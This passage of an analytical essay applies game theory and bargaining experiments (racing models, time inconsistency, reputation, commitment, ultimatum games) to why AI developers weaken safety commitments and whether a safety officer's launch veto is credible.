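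Suppose all capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up expects s(1 − e) from letting it win. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff would then be roughly s − Δ. Overtaking isn't worth it as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. When e is 1, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 90%. Halving e while the lead is 0.4 lowers the chance to 20%.

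This model has no deadline, and nobody in it makes promises. Safety falls because the runner-up gets closer. When teams know nothing about anyone's capability, safety also falls as more teams join.

Later models are less uniformly pessimistic. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of that research. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing cannot be an equilibrium, but pacing can, with the leader holding back to let safety research catch up. At intermediate risk, either can happen. Competition between selfish firms can therefore produce restraint if they fear the same disaster enough, although this becomes harder when firms can hide their latest capabilities from each other.

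People do seem to cut corners even when they don't know which round will be the last. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development in a game with an uncertain end. They report that falling behind drove unsafe development. Their data did not support the comparison they had planned between higher and lower levels of risk, which is awkward for theories in which danger restores caution.

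A race also changes the veto condition. Suppose 5 of the delay cost of 15 is postponed revenue and the other 10 is ground lost to competitors. If every developer had to wait the same month, the delay cost would fall to 5, and even the veto with a breach cost of 4 would be credible. A race can also shrink the added harm. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model anyway, the veto-holder may think her own launch adds almost nothing to the danger, and then a breach cost of 12 is not enough to make the veto credible. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes an extreme version, the "cancellation effect", in which the size of the catastrophic risk does not affect whether a racing firm delays or deploys.

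Gan tries to measure how much of the hurry is due to competition for the commercial prize. In the illustrative calibration, three racing labs go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in 18 months. A common rule that maximised the labs' own joint payoff would stretch this to 69 months. Removing the competition first, before correcting for the shared hazard, closes over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between these two cases. Averaged over both orders, competition accounts for 65% of the gap, and for less if the assumed danger is lower. But Gan set the strength of the competition so that the labs would race at an assumed speed, so the result shows the effect competition could have and is not independent evidence that it is having that effect.

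Axios reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition saying that competitive pressure prevents any lab from slowing down alone.

### Promises that stop being useful once people believe them

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a policymaker can have good reasons to abandon a plan even if nothing unexpected happens and her goals never change. In one of its examples, the best outcome is that nobody builds houses on a flood plain. But if people did build there, the government would want to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build the houses, and the government builds the dams. A promise never to build dams doesn't help unless something forces the government to keep it.

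Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan made in January can take into account how June's decision will influence what people do in the meantime. By June they have already acted, so a manager who picks the best option available then ignores the benefit of that influence. Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem does not come from short-sightedness. It does not require a conflict of interest either, since it arises even in a society of identical households, as Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*.

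A safety promise could fail the same way as the threat not to build dams. If engineers don't believe the promise and the safeguards are late as a result, launching without them may be the managers' best remaining choice.

A safety promise could also fail in the way Kydland and Prescott describe for patents. The prospect of a patent encourages people to invent things, but once an invention exists, society would be better off if everyone could copy it. A safety promise may likewise attract cautious employees and calm critics before the company ever has to delay anything. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, makes an accusation of this kind against Anthropic, which the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Habryka says that employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to a mast, and that they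 gained social acceptance for their work from this belief.

Time inconsistency overlaps with the last-round bargain. It describes the choice managers face when only the company's earlier promise binds them, and if the problem has a fixed end, one solves it by backward induction. Unlike the bargain, it does not require product leaders to push against a safety officer, so a company whose staff all agreed about safety could still go back on its word.

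### Rules that turn out to be badly designed

Karnofsky's more charitable explanation for the rewriting of Anthropic's policy is that the company learned from its mistakes. He thinks public goals work well when they are ambitious but achievable, as was Anthropic's goal of making its models resist jailbreaks on certain dangerous topics. He believes the company would not have got as far on that goal without the policy. But people had based the requirements for more capable models on what would make the risk low, without much regard to what a company could do in time. He saw no plausible way to meet those requirements on schedule except by pausing, possibly for years, or doing something equally drastic.

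*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows that a regulator's ability to keep its promises can depend on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, a regulator promises both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay development by no more than a year. It can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 0.57 times as productive as the paper's central assumption. Below that level, no allocation of computing power can satisfy both, and the regulator has to write the rule before it knows how productive the research is.

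An unachievable safeguard would also cause a delay that badly hurts the company. Discovering that a safeguard will take years instead of months therefore shows both that the rule was badly designed and that the veto won't be enforced. Telling which of these explains why the company dropped the requirement would require knowing whether it would still have done so if delay did it no harm. In Karnofsky's account the answer is partly yes, since he argues that rigid requirements also diverted staff from more useful safety work.

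Other people at Anthropic put more weight on competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026).

### Promises that never bound anyone

A last possibility is that the commitments were always conditional, so there was nothing to loosen. Anthropic always had the right to revise its policy, and the second version let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent ones. GovAI concludes that all of the commitments were therefore conditional in principle, even though the company gave the impression that its promise to pause was binding.

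In the veto condition, a promise like this has a breach cost of zero. The company delays only when the expected harm to itself exceeds the delay cost, just as it would have without the promise.

There are good reasons to doubt that the breach cost was ever zero. Mowshowitz argues that walking back even a soft promise hurts a company, and that how much depends on the circumstances. The reaction to Anthropic's revision seems to support this. Karnofsky also denies that the company could, in any meaningful sense, revise its policy at any time, because he began pushing for the change in February 2025 and it took a year. And if he is right about the work on jailbreaks, the policy changed what people did well before any deadline arrived. Even so, a breach cost above zero can be too small to stop a launch.

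### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | When promises loosen | Part played by rivals | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty last-round veto | When a launch is near, or foreseeable, and its safeguards will be late | Only to make delay more costly | Weaker, on requirements that would hold up the launch |
| Race between developers | When a competitor catches up, whatever the launch schedule | Decisive | Weaker under pressure, and possibly stronger if everyone slows down |
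| Time inconsistency | Once the promise has won trust or influenced other people's plans | None needed | Weaker |
| Badly designed rule | After experience of applying it | None needed | Either way, with reasons the company can explain |
| Promise that never bound | Whenever it becomes inconvenient | None needed | Weaker or vaguer, at little cost |

The predictions about timing are harder to test than they look, because a company that reasons backward from the deadline will act before it. Amending a promise early does the company less harm than abandoning it just before a launch. Karnofsky rejects waiting until the "last possible moment" partly because a change then might have sent a much worse signal to other developers. A long gap between the amendment and the next launch is therefore weak evidence against the bargaining model. A better test is whether the company expected the old requirement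 to delay one of its upcoming models. Anthropic apparently did, since Karnofsky writes that its leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the next thresholds within two years.

There is better evidence on the direction of change. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened, removed or relocated one. These figures exclude 173 new commitments that developers added. If companies were simply learning from experience, one might expect more of the changes to make the rules stricter, though overly ambitious first drafts would also lead to weaker rules later. But Meta's revision and one of Google DeepMind's strengthened more commitments than they weakened. Language models did much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently.

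Companies' explanations for their changes are also relevant, because a company that has learned something should be able to say what it learned. Zhu found that developers did not clearly identify 70% of the weakened commitments in their own accounts, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also found that some developers had weakened commitments without clear justification, but noted that Anthropic published extensive reasons for its revision. The learning explanation is therefore more plausible for Anthropic than for developers that gave no reasons.

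None of this distinguishes an empty veto from a race, since both lead to weaker promises, and leading developers nearly always have a launch approaching and a competitor close behind. Comparing different promises by the same company at the same time may work better. The company faces the same competition in each case, but only some of its promises could delay the next model. If it loosens only those, competition alone doesn't explain the change. GovAI reports that Anthropic kept all the protections it already had in place and weakened only its commitments to stronger ones in the future. The veto condition predicts this, because finished safeguards cannot delay a launch. But it also fits Karnofsky's view that companies should promise what they can achieve, since a finished safeguard is certainly achievable.

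## Theories in which a threat survives the deadline

An analysis of a single launch omits one good reason for a veto-holder to refuse to give way. AI developers release one model after another, so if she gives way in June, she should expect the product leaders to pressure her again in December. She might accept a loss now to avoid that pressure later.

### The chain-store paradox

Reinhard Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978) shows that this reasoning can fail. It describes a chain with shops in many towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. Fighting the first few rivals seems sensible because it could frighten off the rest.

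But in the last town the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market, and the last rival enters regardless of what happened before. A price war in the second-to-last town therefore can't keep the last rival out, and the chain has no reason to fight there either. The same argument applies to each earlier town, so every rival enters and the chain never fights.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that backward induction requires the next rival to be completely confident that the chain will not fight, even if the chain has fought every rival so far. Selten did not expect well-informed players to follow this reasoning, and thought that explaining their behavior would require a theory of limited rationality.

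A safety officer who will review a known number of launches is in the same position as the chain store. If everyone knows that refusing always leaves her worse off than giving way, backward induction predicts that she will give way every time, however many launches there are.

### A small chance that the threat is real

The paradox depends on every rival being certain of the chain's motives. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) instead gave the rivals a small doubt about those motives.

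In their version, a challenger gets 0 by staying out, b by entering unopposed, and b − 1 if the chain fights, where b is between 0 and 1. If the challenger expects a fight with probability q, entering is worth b − q, so it enters only if q is less than b.

With probability p, the chain is "strong", meaning that it would rather fight than share. Otherwise it is "weak". Only the chain knows which it is. A weak chain gets −1 by fighting, 0 by sharing and a by being left alone, where a is greater than 1.

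In the last round, only a strong chain would fight, so the challenger stays out if p is greater than b. One round earlier, a weak chain might fight to pass itself off as strong. If p is below b, it can't do this every time, because a fight would then reveal nothing and the last challenger would enter anyway. In equilibrium, it fights just often enough that anyone who sees a fight raises their estimate of its strength from p to exactly b, which leaves the last challenger indifferent about entering. By Bayes' rule, the estimate after a fight is p divided by the overall probability of a fight, so that probability must be p/b. The challenger in this round stays out if p/b is greater than b, or in other words if p is greater than b². Repeating the step for earlier rounds shows that with n rounds left, the challenger stays out if

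p > bⁿ.

If b is 0.5, deterrence in the last round requires a 50% chance that the chain is strong. With three rounds left it requires 12.5%, with five about 3%, and with ten about 0.1%.

Suppose the challengers start with an estimate of 10%. Nobody enters while four or more rounds are left. With three left, the estimate is below the threshold of 12.5%, so the challenger enters, expecting a 40% chance of a fight. If the chain fights, the estimate rises to 25%. If it shares the market, everyone learns that it is weak, and all later challengers enter too. A weak chain can therefore deter challengers for most of a long game, but not reliably at the end.

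Milgrom and Roberts reached a similar result by letting the challengers suspect that the firm follows a rule of always fighting. Suppose a challenger would lose at least three times as much from a fight as it would gain by entering unopposed, and the challengers initially put the chance that the firm follows the rule at about one in a thousand. A firm that does always fight will then face at most four challenges, however many markets it has.

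Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with observing that the effect can survive even when every challenger knows the chain is weak, as long as each is unsure whether the others know it.

### More than one launch

In the launch example, the veto-holder gets 90 by giving way and 85 by refusing, so she loses 5 if she refuses. If the product leaders expected her to refuse, they might have the safeguards ready on time, and she would get 100. She therefore gains 10 at each launch where they take her seriously, twice what she loses by refusing, so a is 2. Suppose also that the product leaders would gain as much by getting an unprotected launch past her as they would lose if she refused it, so that b is 0.5. With five launches left, she can deter them if they think there is more than about a 3% chance that she would really prefer to refuse. These numbers are invented, but 3% seems a small chance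 for them to assign to someone who got the job because of her views on safety.

A reputation for toughness only helps if the product leaders can respond by getting the safeguards ready. It can't speed up safeguards that are late because nobody knows how to build them.

The safety officer must also care enough about later launches. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a weak chain gives in at the first challenge if its discount factor is below 1/(a + 1), which is one third here. Few people are that impatient about something a few months away, but a chance of leaving the job has the same effect as impatience. A safety officer who was more than two-thirds likely to be gone before the next launch would therefore give in now.

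### What counts as the last round

A deadline alone does not make a launch the last round. The last round could be the veto-holder's final launch before she leaves, or a company's final launch before it runs out of money or is sold to a buyer who doesn't care about its promises.

A sufficiently valuable launch could also work as a last round even though others follow it. Suppose refusing would lower the veto-holder's payoff by 50 instead of 5, and she expects three more launches at which a tough reputation would be worth 10 each. She would then lose 50 to protect a reputation worth 30. A developer might see a launch this way if it expected the model to give it a lasting lead over its competitors. This is worrying because a model that valuable would probably also be among the most dangerous.

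A company's game can continue after one person leaves. In Kreps's *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990), each owner of a firm holds it for one period and then sells its name. An owner who treats customers honestly earns 1 and can sell the name for a price p. An owner who cheats them earns 2, but the name becomes worthless. Honesty is therefore better if p is greater than 1, even for someone about to leave. An AI executive who owns shares could be in a similar position if breaking a safety promise would lower the share price. But the argument works only if each buyer expects to find another buyer. If everyone knew who the last owner would be, that owner would cheat, nobody would pay for the name, and earlier owners would cheat too.

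Most developers presumably expect that there will always be another launch. Milgrom and Roberts show that with endless rounds, a sufficiently patient firm can deter challengers by always fighting, even if everyone knows that it dislikes fighting. But never fighting is also an equilibrium, as are countless patterns in between. A veto-holder facing an endless series of launches could therefore stand firm, but there is little reason to predict that she will.

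### A reputation for what?

The product leaders, too, can build a reputation for pressing ahead whatever happens. Kreps and Wilson also consider a challenger who might be strong, meaning one who gains from entry even if there is a fight. When the same two players meet repeatedly, the result is a game of chicken in which both take losses, each hoping that the other will give in first.

In the continuous-time version of the model, with a = 2 and b = 0.5, the two sides are evenly matched when the probability that the veto-holder is strong equals the square of the probability that the product leaders are. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that they will never back down, she matches them when they think there is a 4% chance that she will never back down. A lower probability is enough for her because she has twice as much to gain from winning as they do, relative to what each side loses in a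 fight.

The company as a whole may prefer a reputation for shipping on time, because customers who plan around a new model dislike delays, and investors may too. Concern for reputation would then give the chief executive a reason to overrule a safety officer, even though it also gives the officer a reason to stand firm.

The need to assume an initial doubt is a weakness in using these theories for prediction. Kreps and Wilson suspect that a theorist could derive any result he wanted by choosing that doubt cleverly enough, and they say that game theory provides no basis for the choice. A 3% suspicion that a company will never launch an unsafe model and a 3% suspicion that it will never miss a date have opposite effects, and nobody has measured either.

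Reputations also require other people to see what a player has done, as Milgrom and Roberts note. Product leaders know whether the safety officer refused them last time, but the public usually sees only that the model came out. A safety officer could therefore have a strong reputation for refusing inside a company whose promises to the public have little credibility.

### Binding moves

A player with a reputation can still give in at any time. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) considers what a bargainer can gain by giving up that freedom. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would leave him worse off than not buying, because he would gain less than $4,000 from the house and lose $5,000 on the bet. If nobody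 else wants the house, the seller's best choice is to accept $16,000.

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls continually seeing the idea of binding oneself in practice while he worked on foreign aid and military negotiations in the early 1950s. He wrote in the original essay that "freedom may be freedom to capitulate".

A developer could make a similar bet by posting a bond that it would lose if it launched without the promised safeguards. In the launch example, anything that raised the veto-holder's breach cost from 4 to more than 9 would make her threat credible. Laws and outside audits can also raise the breach cost.

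The bet works only if the buyer can't cancel it. If he and the third party could agree to cancel it, the seller would tell him to do that and then ask for $19,000. A bond that the company's own board could waive would have the same defect.

Somebody must also be able to tell whether the company has broken its promise. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study commitments that others can check afterwards by observing what the players did. They argue that courts or damage to reputation could enforce such commitments, and that almost any outside enforcement seems to require this kind of check. Outsiders could easily check a promise to publish an outside assessor's report 30 days before a launch, but they could not check a promise to reduce a risk to an acceptable level unless the company also committed to who would decide what was acceptable.

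Binding oneself can also backfire if the other side takes advantage. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they both cooperated. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, note that no one-sided, unconditional commitment leads to mutual cooperation in this game, because a player who binds herself to cooperate makes it safe for the other to defect. But if each commits to cooperate only if the other does the same, cooperation can be an equilibrium. This is a reason for a developer in a race to promise to delay if its competitors do, although a single competitor that refuses to delay can release all the others from such a promise.

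### When both sides bind themselves

In 1982 Vincent Crawford modelled a bargain in which both players try to commit themselves to their demands, and neither knows in advance how much it would lose by backing down. After making its demand, each learns what it would lose, but not what the other would. They may then fail to agree, even though some agreement would be better for both.

A simplified example shows why sensible people would take this risk. Two players are dividing a sum worth 1. Each can stay flexible or publicly demand 0.7, and a player who makes the demand has a 30% chance of getting stuck, meaning unable to back down. If neither is stuck, they split the sum equally. If one is stuck, that player gets 0.7 and the other gets 0.3. If both are stuck, they get nothing.

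Against a flexible opponent, a player gets 0.56 on average by making the demand and 0.5 by staying flexible. Against an opponent who makes the demand, the player gets 0.455 by also making it and 0.44 by staying flexible. Each player therefore does better by making the demand, whatever the other does. But when both make it, they get nothing 9% of the time, and each averages 0.455 instead of the 0.5 they would get if both stayed flexible.

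Deadlock depends on uncertainty about the penalty for backing down. In the models that Chlass and Miettinen summarise, where everyone knows the penalty and the players choose whether to accept it, commitments typically affect who gets what without causing deadlock. A company that wants a firm safety rule without a standoff should therefore make the penalty for breaking it clear to everyone before setting the launch date. Otherwise, an executive who has promised customers a model in June and a safety officer who has publicly promised to block it may both discover too late how hard it is to retreat.

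### Delegation

A company can also give the veto to someone who loses nothing by delay. Schelling observed that an insurance company can threaten to go to court over a car accident more convincingly than a driver can, because the insurer has a reputation to protect in later cases. The driver therefore does better by letting the insurer negotiate.

A veto-holder with no stake in the launch date loses nothing from a delay, so she refuses if she would lose anything from the harm or the broken promise. This also improves the offer she gets. If she stood to lose 15 from a delay, product leaders could win her consent with partial safeguards, but because she loses nothing, they have to complete the safeguards. She also needs a stake in the harm or the promise, because otherwise she is indifferent and might approve any launch.

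Delegation fails if the company can easily take the veto back. Suppose the chief executive has the payoffs in the launch example, where he loses 6 from the harm, 4 from the breach and 15 from a delay. He can replace the independent safety officer who holds the veto, at a further loss of 3 from bad publicity. Replacing her and launching would lose him 13 in total, which is less than the 15 he would lose by delaying, so he replaces her. If he lost 6 from the bad publicity instead, the total would be 16, and he would keep her.

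Other people must also understand what the new safety officer wants. Sauerberg and Oesterheld discuss schemes in which a player instructs a representative to pursue goals different from the player's own. To believe that the representative will pursue those goals, others seem to need a clear view of how the representative decides, which is hard to get when the representative is a person. If product leaders wrongly think the safety officer is secretly as keen to launch as they are, they will leave the safeguards until too late, and she will then have to refuse.

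This arrangement has a drawback even when it works. If a useful model arrives three months late, its users may miss three months of benefits, and a veto-holder with no stake in the launch has no reason to care about that loss.

### Stubborn bargainers and the rush at the deadline

Bargains over safeguards often allow a compromise, such as a smaller release or fewer tests. In 2000 Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul published a model of how people reach a compromise when each suspects that the other might be stubborn. In *Reputational Bargaining*, a survey of the work that followed, Fanning and Wolitzky (2020) explain the model with a simple game that has no deadline. Two players divide a dollar. Each has a small chance of being stubborn, which means demanding a fixed share and never accepting less. The two demands add up to more than a dollar. An ordinary player can pretend to be stubborn for a while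 and then give in.

Suppose each player demands 0.6 and money loses 10% of its value a month. A player who gives in now gets 0.4. Waiting costs about 0.04 a month and gains 0.2 if the other player gives in first. The players are therefore willing to keep waiting only if each gives in at a rate of 0.04/0.2, or 20% a month. The longer a player holds out, the more likely that player is to be stubborn. If the chance was 5% at the start, it reaches 100% after 15 months, by which time any ordinary player has given in.

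A player can do better by asking for less. If one player demands 0.55 and the other still demands 0.6, the one demanding 0.6 must give in at the very start with a probability of about 28%. The more modest player leaves more for her opponent, who therefore loses more by waiting, so she has to give in at a faster rate to make waiting worthwhile for him. If she doesn't give in, he becomes convinced sooner that she is stubborn. A safety officer might therefore get further by insisting on the two tests that matter most than on all twenty.

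In this model, players do not generally gain from extreme demands. Fanning and Wolitzky report that when stubborn players are very rare and could hold many different positions, the players divide the money almost as they would in Rubinstein's bargaining game with rapid offers and no deadline, so equally patient players get about half each.

Jack Fanning became interested in deadlines in the summer of 2011, when the US Congress nearly let the government default before agreeing to raise its debt limit, according to Brown University's profile *Jack Fanning*. Fanning (2016), in *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines*, added a deadline with uncertain timing. How quickly players give in depends on how much they lose by waiting. They lose very little early on, so after some agreements at the very start there is a long lull. As the deadline approaches, the danger of waiting and the number of agreements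 both grow rapidly, though some pairs never agree.

A launch usually has an announced date, but how long the remaining safety work will take is uncertain. The *Supplement to "Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines"* covers this case, using the example of football clubs that agree a transfer before midnight but might not finish the paperwork in time. Suppose two sides each demand 60% of something, and both get nothing if they miss a deadline 30 days away. Once they agree, the work takes up to ten days, with every length equally likely. The only harm in waiting is the risk of missing the deadline, and each side has a 5% chance of being stubborn.

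Fanning's formulas then imply that nobody gives in during the first 20 days, because an agreement reached by then is certain to be ready in time. All the concessions come between day 20 and about day 28. The two sides miss the date about 20% of the time, although they would certainly have met it by agreeing in the first week.

Missing a launch date seldom destroys everything at stake, and the bargain favours whoever minds the delay less. Fanning finds that when stubborn players are very rare and their demands are fixed, the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution, however impatient either player is. That solution gives better terms to a player with a better fallback, so a veto-holder who could live with a postponement has an advantage over product leaders who couldn't.

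*Building reputation at the edge of the cliff* models two players who can keep revising their actions until a deadline. If one of them is building a reputation, there can be a burst of activity at the end and a real risk of a bad outcome. If both are, substantial delay is always possible.

News due before the deadline can make agreement harder to reach. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a model in which the players will learn at a known time how much further delay hurts each of them. Both make aggressive demands and wait, hoping that the news will be bad for the other side. Some compromises would benefit both, but offering one only makes the opponent more eager to wait for the news. Product leaders and safety staff who are both waiting for a competitor's announcement could behave the same way.

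A player with an attractive alternative to a deal does not need to look stubborn. In a model by Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel, which Fanning and Wolitzky also describe, two players who would each rather walk away than accept a stubborn opponent's terms stop pretending to be stubborn and agree immediately. This might apply to a safety officer who would rather resign than sign off, provided the product leaders also had an alternative they preferred to giving in to her.

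How well any of these models describes real negotiations is an open question. Fanning and Wolitzky call applying them to data from outside the laboratory "a wide open area". They also point out that the models assume stubbornness without fully explaining where it comes from.

In most of these models, neither player controls the deadline. Ozyurt (2015), in *'Take it or Leave it' Offers*, lets one player influence it and finds that bargaining power shifts to that player. In an AI company, the people who choose the launch date are usually the ones who want to launch.

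## Laboratory experiments on last-round threats

In theory, whether a threat survives the deadline depends on what theorists assume about the players. In a laboratory, an experimenter can set the deadline and payoffs and see what people do. Researchers have published thousands of ultimatum experiments and variations since 1982, and responders often refuse offers that they should accept according to backward induction.

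### The first ultimatum experiment

In September 1977 the economist Werner Güth, who had just become a professor in Cologne, received 1,000 German marks from the organisers of a workshop to run experiments. He wanted to know whether people would still divide money fairly in the simplest possible strategic bargain (Güth and Kocher, 2013, *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*). He reported the experiments with Schmittberger and Schwarze in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (1982).

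Twenty-one pairs of people divided sums of DM 4 to DM 10. Proposers offered 37% on average, and seven of them offered exactly half, according to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*. One responder refused DM 1.20 out of DM 4. When experienced players played the game a week later, the average offer fell to 32%, a little closer to the theoretical prediction, but responders moved no closer to it, refusing five of the 21 offers.

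Güth and Kocher think the refusals are a bigger problem for game theory than the generous offers. An even split is a Nash equilibrium, and a proposer may offer it out of kindness or fear of refusal. But a responder who turns down DM 1.20 in the only round of a bargain is carrying out a threat that is supposed to be empty.

### Refusals across 75 experiments

Twenty-one pairs is a small sample, but later experimenters found similar results. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40.4% of the money and responders refused 16.2% of the offers.

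The refusal rate is this low mainly because proposers seldom make offers that responders are likely to refuse. Güth and Kocher report that responders almost always accept offers of 40% to 50%, but that acceptance falls quickly toward zero below 20%. A proposer who cares only about money therefore does best to offer 40% or 50%. Some participants work out the backward-induction solution and act on it, but more often than not they fail to reach an agreement.

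The threat to refuse a poor offer works in the laboratory, and responders usually don't have to carry it out. They presumably resent poor offers enough to find refusing worthwhile.

In some experiments, responders have to name the lowest offer they will accept before they see the actual offer, and the experimenter holds them to it. In the meta-analysis, Oosterbeek and colleagues found that the refusal rate was about 13 percentage points higher in these experiments than in those where responders reacted to a real offer. People may set a stricter standard for a hypothetical offer than for money in front of them.

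A safety framework is also a standard that people write before they face the decision. If the comparison holds, we should expect some backsliding at the launch date, even from people who meant what they wrote. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two sets of experiments had different participants and just 16% of the results came from experiments that used the advance method.

### When refusing gets expensive

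The median sum in the meta-analysis was $10, so a responder who refused a fifth of it gave up $2. A veto-holder at an AI company may have far more to lose, and people who will give up $2 to punish a low offer might not give up $200,000.

Whether people still refuse poor offers at higher stakes depends on how much their resentment grows with the sum. If a poor offer is as unpleasant for Ann as losing $5, she will refuse $2 out of $10 but accept $200 out of $1,000. If it is instead always as unpleasant as losing 30% of the whole sum, she will refuse a fifth of any amount.

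The same distinction applies to the launch example, where the veto-holder loses 10 by giving in to the product leaders (6 from the added harm and 4 from the broken promise) and 15 from the delay if she refuses. If giving in would also humiliate her as much as losing another 6, she refuses. If she would lose 50 from the delay instead of 15, she gives in despite the humiliation.

In the meta-analysis, responders cared more about their share than about the size of the total sum. At the average stakes, enlarging the total by 48% reduced refusals about as much as raising the responder's share by one percentage point. For example, raising an offer of 40 out of 100 to 59 out of 148 would reduce refusals about as much as raising it to 41 out of 100. But few of these experiments involved large sums. The largest was 17.6% of a country's annual income per person, or about nine weeks' income.

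Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, raised the stakes much further by running the game in Indian villages, where a research budget buys more. They varied the sum by a factor of 1,000, up to roughly a year's income. Proposers rarely make low offers, so the researchers also designed the game to nudge them into doing so.

*On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games* (2015), a summary of the experiment, reports that responders refused more than a quarter of offers when the sum was about a month's income, but only one of 24 when it was about a year's income. The drop is more striking because proposers offered a smaller share as the stakes rose, which would normally lead to more refusals. But it rests on very few decisions, and the true refusal rate at the highest stakes could be as high as about 20%.

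These results suggest that resentment alone won't make an executive block a launch if the delay would cost her several years' income. But the villagers' behaviour suggests that a safety officer on a fixed salary might well refuse on principle if the delay would cost her no more than a few weeks' pay.

### What responders know and when they decide

Refusals also depend on what responders know about the offer. In one variation that Güth and Kocher describe, responders had to accept or refuse without knowing the offer. They accepted, as the theory predicts, and proposers offered them less than in an ordinary ultimatum game. In a later version with two possible sums of money, a few responders refused, apparently to discourage proposers in general from exploiting responders.

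A board is in a similar position when it must decide whether to approve a launch without knowing how much safety work remains. It can refuse, but it can't point to a specific shortcoming, and product leaders who know this have less reason to finish the work.

A proposer can also gain by not knowing how much the responder would receive. When Conrads and Irlenbusch let proposers remain ignorant of this, responders accepted almost every offer. If people judge companies the same way, an executive who never ordered a dangerous-capability test may meet less resistance than one who ordered it and ignored the result. Safety frameworks would then have good reason to specify which tests the company must run and when.

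Responders seem to tolerate unequal offers better when the proposer has a claim to the money. In most experiments the money is a gift from the experimenter, and an even split is the obvious way to share a gift. When Güth and Tietz instead auctioned the two roles, people paid about twice as much to be the proposer as to be the responder. They then divided the money roughly two to one in the proposer's favor, and hardly anyone split it equally. Product leaders who have spent a year building a model may similarly feel that the launch decision is theirs, and a safety officer may partly agree.

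Some refusals seem to come from momentary anger. When Grimm and Mengel made responders wait before deciding, the responders refused fewer unfair offers. Sutter and colleagues found more refusals under tight time pressure, although the difference disappeared with repeated play. A company usually has weeks to think about a launch, so it probably makes fewer such refusals than a student with a few seconds to answer.

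### Bargains with several rounds

The ultimatum game tests only the last step of backward induction. To test the rest, experimenters add rounds and reduce the sum being divided after each refusal, which has the same effect as a discount factor.

In 1985 Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton used a two-round game in which refusing the first offer cut the money to a quarter. The responder could refuse and then claim that whole quarter as proposer in the last round, so backward induction predicts an opening offer of 25%. They concluded that backward induction with ordinary self-interest gave a reasonable prediction except in one-round ultimatum games, especially once players had a little experience.

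Güth and Tietz doubted this and tried two more extreme versions. In one, a refusal cut the money to a tenth of its original amount, so the responder should settle for a tenth at the start. In the other, a refusal cut it by only a tenth, so the first proposer should keep a tenth, as Bob should in the two-round bargain with a discount factor of 0.9. Players in both versions refused to accept a division that left one of them with only a tenth. Binmore's game was a gentler test, because an offer of a quarter is much less insulting than an offer of a tenth.

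In *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Theory of Bargaining*, Neelin, Sonnenschein and Spiegel (1988) reproduced Binmore's finding that proposers in a two-round game did not simply offer half. But the theory predicted offers poorly in their longer games, where opening offers tended to match the amount that would be left in the second round, as if the players thought the game would end then.

Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth reported in 1989 that responders turned down unfair first offers even when they could not earn as much in a later round. A responder might, for example, refuse $3 when only $2.50 would be left to divide. According to *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses*, offers in experiments of this kind usually differ systematically from the predicted ones.

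When Güth and colleagues let the sum of money under negotiation grow in some rounds and shrink in others, participants usually tried to agree in the round where it was largest. People seem willing to wait for a bigger total, which is encouraging for cases where safeguards would make a product more valuable.

### Fairness or failure to look ahead

A proposer who offers more than backward induction predicts might want to be fair, might fear that the other player will refuse out of anger, or might not have worked out what happens in later rounds. All of these lead to the same offer. Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, found a way to tell these explanations apart.

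Participants in one experiment bargained over $5 for up to three rounds, with the money halving after each refusal. The first player would propose again in the last round and could claim the remaining $1.25. In the second round, the other player would therefore have to offer $1.25 of the $2.50 and keep the other $1.25. The first player should foresee this and open with an offer of $1.25, but the average opening offer was $2.11.

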